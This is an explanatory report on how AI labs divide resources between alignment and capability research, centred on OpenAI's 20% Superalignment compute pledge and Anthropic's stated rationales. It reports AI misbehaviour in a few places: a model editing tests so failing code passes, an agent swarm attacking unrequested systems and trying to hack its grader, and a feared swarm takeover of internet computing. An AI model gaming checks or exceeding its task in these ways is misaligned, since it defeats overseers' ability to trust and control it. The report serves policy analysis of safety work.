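# How AI Labs Divide Resources Between Alignment and Capability Research

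## What labs divide, and what counts as alignment research

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Every lab has limited computer chips, money and skilled people, and most of these go to making models more capable and running them for customers. A much smaller part goes to finding out whether the models do what their developers intend, and to fixing them when they do not. People in AI policy disagree about how small that part is and whether it should be larger. Labs publish few figures on it, and those figures depend heavily on which work is counted as safety and which total it is divided by.

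### Alignment, safety and capability research

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix software that fails its tests, and the model edits the tests so that the broken software passes. Alignment researchers look for this behaviour, work out what in the training rewarded it, and change the training.

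Safety research is the broader category that labs usually report. It includes alignment research, along with work on misuse, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities under the company's risk rules, and then confined Astra to higher-security research environments. Tests for such capabilities measure how much damage someone could do by misusing a model. Even a perfectly obedient model could fail them, so they count as safety research but not alignment research.

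Any count of researchers depends on whether it covers alignment or safety. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an Alignment group, which works on the risks of AI models and on keeping future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". It separately lists an Interpretability group, which studies how language models work internally, and a Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities. A count of Anthropic's alignment researchers could reasonably include the first group or the first two, while a count of its safety researchers would probably include all three.

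Capability research makes models more able. For example, a team might try a new mixture of training data on small models, see their mathematics scores rise, and use the mixture in the next large training run. In OpenAI's description of the general process, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and "unsafe or misaligned behavior during training", and add the successful ideas to a core training run. Catching unsafe or misaligned behavior is alignment work by any ordinary definition, but a lab could easily leave it out of its safety budget because it happens inside a capability project.

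Mixed-purpose work improves both safety and capability. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Raters mark down insults and falsehoods as well as answers that ignore the question, so the model becomes both better behaved and more useful. Reinforcement learning more broadly, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, also serves both purposes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, similarly writes in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that the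 techniques developers apply after a model's initial training can improve its reasoning or stop it from answering malicious requests.

There is no neutral way to classify work that could count as either alignment or capability research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research because they want to restrict it. A lab reporting on its own safety effort has a reason to count them as alignment.

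### Compute, money, staff and AI labour

Compute is the use of AI chips. Labs rent or own several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. It doesn't adjust for time the chip sits idle.

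A lab can move compute between projects faster than it can move any other resource. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number assigned to the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Compute taken from one activity goes to safety only if somebody decides to put it there.

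Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on training and research compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs. The breakdown is somewhat speculative because it relies on second-hand accounts of the company's projections near the end of the year. If it is about right, compute made up 70% of spending, so safety's share of total spending would be closer to its share of compute than to its share of payroll.

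Staff is the easiest resource for outsiders to count, using team pages and job titles. The newest resource is AI labour. Researchers now hand much of their coding and experimental work to agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the recent doubling time of that usage at roughly a month. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

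Running time is a loose measure of labour, though. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. AI labour also runs on chips, so adding it to a compute figure risks counting it twice.

The safety share can differ widely from one of these resources to the next, because different research needs different inputs. Suppose one in ten of a lab's researchers works on safety, and each of them uses a third as much compute as a capability researcher. Safety then has 10% of the researchers but under 4% of the compute they all use. Anthropic has argued in its own defence that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute does not directly show the whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures.

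That argument is convenient for a company with a low compute share, but it has some merit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on about $18,000 of compute. Other safety work needs more. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, most of the compute in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, and a lab can only do that sort of test on its largest models. Neither example settles how much compute safety research could usefully absorb.

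### How large the total is, and where it goes

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

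Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated these figures from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed for its computing fleet (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts), the mix of chips Nvidia was selling each year and the power each type draws. The 90% range for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills, gives nearly the same estimate for 2025 but about 506,000 for 2024, so the size of the fleet at the end of 2025 is more certain than its growth rate that year.

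The estimates for the other labs are rougher. Epoch AI's median for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million at the end of 2025, but the range is 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how much of its fleet the lab gets. The median for Anthropic is 1.19 million, based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, described Anthropic's capacity to investors.

Researchers of any kind can use only part of this compute. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models, mostly to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, which covers research, experiments and training, and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion is partly a guess, because press reports gave $3 billion for training plus $1 billion a year for research costs spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. By 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly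 between R&D and inference. Anthropic's 2025 figures work out at roughly 60% for R&D and 40% for inference.

A shift like OpenAI's can change safety's share of a lab's total compute even when the split among research teams stays the same. If a lab had kept safety at 5% of R&D compute through the same shift, safety's share of all compute would have fallen from 3.7% to 2.5%.

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed on the stock market. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of a final run by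 dividing its estimated number of operations by the speed chips achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on other things, such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released.

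Safety researchers compete for chips mainly with many capability experiments, and less with the final training run. Safety's share of spending also depends on what a critic or company means by "training". A $50 million safety project would have equalled 10% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, but 1% of what it spent on R&D compute.

A lab whose total compute is growing quickly can truthfully announce a large expansion of safety research while safety's share falls. If a lab with OpenAI's capacity had given safety 5% throughout, safety's allotment would have risen from about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 87,000 two years later. If it had cut the share to 1% over that period, safety would still have ended with more than three times the compute it started with. But the compute for everything else grows too, and if alignment gets harder as models become more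 powerful, the absolute amount may be the wrong measure to watch.

### One lab, four safety shares

An invented example shows how much the choice of total matters. A lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers and 4 to run safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen another model's inputs or outputs for misuse. Another 46 go to capability research, 6 to mixed-purpose work, and 4 to research that serves safety alone. These last three uses make up the lab's R&D compute, which totals 56 units.

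| What counts as safety | Out of which total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research alone (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research alone (4) | R&D compute (56) | 7% |
| Safety research and mixed-purpose work (10) | R&D compute (56) | 18% |
| Safety research, mixed-purpose work and classifiers (14) | R&D compute and classifiers (60) | 23% |

All four percentages are correct, so a critic could accurately quote 4% and the lab's press office 23%, nearly six times as much. The largest increase comes from including mixed-purpose work, the item on which reasonable people are least likely to agree. The classifiers raise a different problem because they protect the public, but running them produces no new knowledge about alignment, and the number of chips they use grows with the number of customers.

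If demand then doubles and the lab rents 40 more units to serve it, safety research falls from 4% of all compute to under 3%, even though its researchers have as much compute as before. Its share of R&D compute stays at 7%. R&D compute is therefore usually the better total to measure against for questions about research priorities. Anthropic used it when estimating a safety share of roughly 6% for one week in July 2026, a figure covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure can be compared with another lab's only if both companies sorted their mixed-purpose work in the same way.

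## Why labs say they fund alignment research

Labs publish far more about why they do alignment research than about how much of it they do. Their announcements, essays and safety policies give five main reasons, and these lead to very different budgets. A lab that sees alignment as an unsolved problem with a deadline should fund whatever it takes to meet it. A lab that thinks alignment makes products sell hardly needs a separate safety budget. A lab that says its safety researchers need to work on the strongest models can use the same reason to justify spending most of its money on capability.

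### Solving alignment before much stronger systems arrive

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), existing methods such as training on human feedback depend on people judging a model's output. People won't be able to reliably judge the output of systems much smarter than they are, so these methods will eventually stop working. OpenAI believed such systems could arrive within the decade and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

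Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to illustrate the difficulty of supervising a model more skilled than its supervisors. A novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. In the same way, if a model designs a security system that no engineer fully understands, the people rating the design can reward it only for looking secure.

OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale up its work with vast amounts of compute, rather than rely on human researchers to find the whole solution. Other AI systems would help evaluate tasks that people find hard to judge. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and would test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models. This plan helps explain why OpenAI made its pledge in compute, promising 20% of what it had secured by then. Sources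 told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that.

Critics of this argument mostly accept that the problem is urgent but doubt that anyone can solve it on a lab's timetable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, labs would have to slow their capability research as well as give alignment teams more chips. Using AI to speed up safety research is also circular, since a lab has to trust an automated alignment researcher before it can rely on its results.

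Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, argued in 2023 that people only have to align the next generation of models, which can then help align the generation after that. He said this was much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. The disagreement is about whether researchers can check each generation well enough before they depend on it.

### Building the strongest models in order to study them

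Anthropic's founding argument is that safety research has to happen on frontier models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. In *Core views*, Anthropic says that large models differ in kind from small ones and that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by judging answers against written principles. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will produce evidence strong enough to convince people.

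On this view, access to another company's models would not be enough, because Anthropic also wants an organisation that knows how to put new safety research into real systems quickly. *The Checklist*, by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the current period, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Bowman writes that Anthropic would lose most of its opportunity to contribute if it ran short of compute or botched a major training run.

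The argument that safety research depends on capability research sets no upper limit on how much capability research a lab should do. A lab could use it to defend spending either 2% or 40% of its research compute on safety.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three broad possibilities:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and economic or political disruption.
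- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate case, where it thought it could make the most difference. In the pessimistic case, it would collect evidence of the danger and warn others. It expected its resource allocation to change rapidly as it learned which case was true. But it acknowledged that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A company that builds stronger models to learn which case is true could therefore get the answer too late.

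The most common objection is that building frontier models speeds up the race that makes them dangerous. Anthropic called this a "difficult trade-off" in 2023 and showed some restraint. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before offering it to the public, and it generally did not publish its capability research. By November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending a less restrained approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

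That concession came twelve days after the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and uses "safety branding" to attract investors and employees. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

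Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as well as safety researchers and AI ethicists. An accelerationist can sign over the charge that Anthropic lobbies for self-serving regulation, while someone campaigning for a pause can sign over the charge that it is racing. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence for any one charge.

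The easiest charge to check concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Core views*, the company had promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, describes the resulting policy as a promise to stop building if capabilities exceeded Anthropic's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the company reasoned that a developer bound by such commitments would fall behind others while doing little to reduce the overall risk.

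Anthropic had already faced a similar accusation in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from its research staff. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had loosened seven months earlier.

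Amodei's November essay gives a fuller defence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. He says those firms almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them. This partly answers an earlier complaint by Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, that the 2023 essay never explained why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how the company would resist its own incentives to accelerate. Amodei adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

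The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account of his recruiting. He says in a footnote that the mechanism also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Leading therefore brings some extra influence and acceleration, but Amodei doesn't estimate how much of either.

The two defences are also in tension. The case for the February change depends on one company's restraint doing little to reduce the overall risk, while the Race to the Top depends on one company's good example changing the whole industry. Both can be true if rivals copy cheap practices and ignore expensive ones. But a pause is about the most expensive practice, so a company's example would have the least influence on whether rivals pause, which is where critics most want to see it.

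Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he isn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than the competition. He is sure, however, that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, the size of Anthropic's safety budget matters less than how hard the company works to end the race.

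### Alignment that pays for itself

A model that insults customers or invents facts is hard to sell, so a lab that wants revenue has to do some alignment research. In *Core views*, Anthropic separates "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which tests whether models are aligned and how well the training methods will work on more capable models. Anthropic describes these methods as often economically valuable and hopes that proof of their value will encourage other developers to invest more in safety.

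Amodei has extended the argument to interpretability research. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* says that Anthropic will try to turn this research into a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who don't like that should invest in interpretability too.

Some people in AI safety have long questioned whether training on human feedback counts as safety research, since it also helped make chatbots profitable. Anthropic says it does, because later methods, including Constitutional AI and automated searches for harmful behaviour, built on it, and because a more honest model is also a better assistant for alignment researchers.

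That is a reasonable defence of the work already done, but it doesn't show that the market will pay for the rest. Customers pay for behaviour they can see. Anthropic itself warns that people may accidentally reward misleading advice, and a model that gives confident, subtly wrong financial advice could please its users for a long time. Customers also have no reason to pay today for alignment methods that, according to Anthropic, may be inefficient or useful only once models are more capable.

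Commercial pressure is likely to lead labs to fund a good deal of alignment capabilities research and much less alignment science. That is a problem if alignment turns out to be hard, because Anthropic expects to depend more on alignment science in that case. If both are counted together, the share of resources spent on safety could rise while alignment science, the part that most needs deliberate funding, stayed flat.

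### Raising safety effort as models become more capable

Labs' safety frameworks tie precautions to test results. A framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards a lab needs before it continues to develop or deploy a model that has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way. So does Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, which calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels".

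*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, assumes that capability will not make large sudden jumps as developers add compute and research effort. If so, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next one arrives. If a model did jump past several capability thresholds at once, the lab would discover that it needed safeguards too late to develop them.

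OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a strict version of the argument in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, a reasoned argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intent. By then OpenAI had paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards.

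This approach is appealing because it puts effort where the danger is, but it doesn't determine how much research a lab should fund. A lab could satisfy many requirements with safeguard classifiers and better security while doing very little alignment research.

The main objection is that the lab writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can change the rules when they become burdensome. Critics see the February 2026 change at Anthropic as an example. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was reporting the same pattern across the industry.

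Others object to what the frameworks measure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's policy has always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm current models can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Mistral, a French developer that lets customers download and modify its models, told Axios that those customers can build in the safety controls they need. It thinks it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

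Labs have partly conceded the criticism that they evaluate their own work. Amodei now wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside the companies. Such laws would make it harder for a lab to drop a commitment quietly, and would remove the excuse Anthropic needed in February, because competitors would face the same rules.

### Using the time that pacing gains

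Anthropic's chief executive made the newest argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason was that AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors since roughly the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

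Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to advance alignment.

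Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). The next day he said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have drawbacks, but that they would be worth accepting to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

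Amodei followed on 30 November with a proposal for legislation, and said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

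Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that a race costing billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. An agreed slowdown would let the leading companies save money without losing their places. Amodei's case for coordination partly supports this suspicion, because he says it would allow time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also asks for government help with the forms of coordination that competition law makes difficult.

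Amodei replies that Anthropic has put caution ahead of profit and has supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. The delayed training run is a stronger reply, since a company that holds back its own model while rivals keep working takes a real commercial risk, although six weeks is a short delay. A company can also benefit from a policy that is good for everyone else, so its motive doesn't show whether pacing would work.

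Lifland's criticism is more serious on that question. He thinks a slowdown would need to last many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough. He would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China was determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

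Pacing also does nothing for alignment unless labs move people and chips to it. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, extra training on other models made up for most of the drop. Amodei calls for using the time wisely and describes the evaluator commitment as part of a push to "redouble" Anthropic's safety and alignment efforts. A lab could state how much research compute it will move to alignment during a delay, which would give outsiders a promise they could check.

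### From stated reasons to actual amounts

Statements like these are good evidence of the priorities a lab's leaders want to be known for, and some evidence of their actual priorities. They are most credible when they go against the speaker's interests, as when Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it. They also give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Critics could object so strongly to the February 2026 change because Anthropic had put its intentions in writing in 2023.

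Labs say very little about how much they devote to alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement was unusual in giving a percentage. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. Two months earlier, the company had estimated that roughly 6% of its research compute in one week went to safety. Both statements could be true, since "efforts" includes staff time and policy work, but readers could not have worked out the 6% figure from the essay.

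## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge

OpenAI made the 20 percent pledge when it announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ten months later it disbanded the team, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI maintained that it was keeping the pledge. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI left so many of the pledge's terms undefined that it could refuse the team's requests for chips without clearly breaking the pledge.

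### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged to give "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI didn't say how much compute that was, how much it would provide each year, or who would check that it kept the pledge.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. That amount is unclear because OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. "Secured" could therefore mean only the chips it was already using, or also those it had contracted for but not yet received.

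Many people thought OpenAI had pledged more than it had. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company would acquire in that time. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also left out the limit on which compute counted. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

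The schedule was also vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team can't plan large experiments if it doesn't know whether its chips will arrive in 2023 or 2027. Late delivery itself could have made scientific sense, because the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI hoped to build might have needed most of its compute at the end.

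OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. It announced the new team and the 20% for "this effort" in the same sentence, so most readers would assume the compute was for the team. Later in the announcement, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, disinformation and bias. OpenAI probably meant the compute for any team working on superintelligence alignment, but not for safety work in general.

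### What the team received

Kahn's account, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, relies on about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work. They said that each team at OpenAI had a regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects that came up between budget meetings. According to these sources, Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20%, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

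The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, as a stand-in for people controlling AI systems smarter than themselves. One source said the shortage of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean the boardroom fight wasn't the only cause.

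Anonymous testimony is hard to weigh because readers can't judge the witnesses' motives, and people who lost an internal contest for chips have an obvious motive to exaggerate. But these witnesses had good reason to withhold their names, since they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements said that it could take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. About six people agree that the team got nowhere near 20%, so there was probably a large shortfall. Its size is much less certain, because Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, and members of a team of about 25 may not have known how much compute the whole company had secured.

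The best-placed named witness is Leike, who had run the team and resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports him saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. He wrote of his team's last few months, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". He made the complaint under his own name while those exit agreements were still in use, so there is little reason to doubt the shortage. But he gave no figure, and "sometimes" is milder than the anonymous accounts of routine refusals.

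William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). His testimony is a good source for the general complaint because people have strong reasons to be careful when testifying to Congress. But "resources" could mean staff or management support as well as chips, and Saunders also didn't say what share of compute the team received. The named witnesses support the claim that the team struggled to get resources, but only the anonymous ones put its share of compute far below 20%.

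After Leike left, OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, gave a later date at a 2026 trial, testifying that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both its AGI Readiness team and Superalignment (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). News reports from May 2024 are better evidence of the date than her testimony two years later, although part of the group may have kept working together for longer.

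OpenAI may have had a research reason for withholding the chips. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean testing models under development much more and working less on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. If OpenAI's leaders had come to think Superalignment's research was less useful than they had hoped, moving chips elsewhere could have been reasonable. But OpenAI's public promise covered four years, and when senators asked about it that summer, the company said the promise still stood.

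### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter of 22 July 2024, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and for the actual percentage if not. Their wording helped OpenAI because it left out the original pledge's phrase "to date" and referred to safety instead of superintelligence alignment.

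Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across OpenAI, not just one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had provided so far. Altman also restated the pledge the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced.

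| Statement | 20% of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

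Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved the compute for a single team, since the announcement mentioned contributions from many teams. But he described a broader purpose than the 2023 pledge, in which OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models separately. By 2024 OpenAI was counting safety efforts throughout the company, which could include work it would have done anyway to sell ChatGPT.

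Leike's complaint also applies under the wider definition. In a passage quoted by The Blaze, he wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness, alignment and several related subjects. He thought OpenAI was neglecting both his own team's research and most of what Kwon later counted towards the pledge.

A signed letter to senators is strong evidence of OpenAI's official position but weak evidence that safety researchers received the compute, because Kwon committed the company to little that anyone could check. OpenAI could have provided almost none of the promised compute by July 2024 and still truthfully said that it meant to deliver all of it by July 2027. Kahn's sources could likewise be right about the team's first ten months without proving that OpenAI broke its literal promise.

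### How the pledge shrinks

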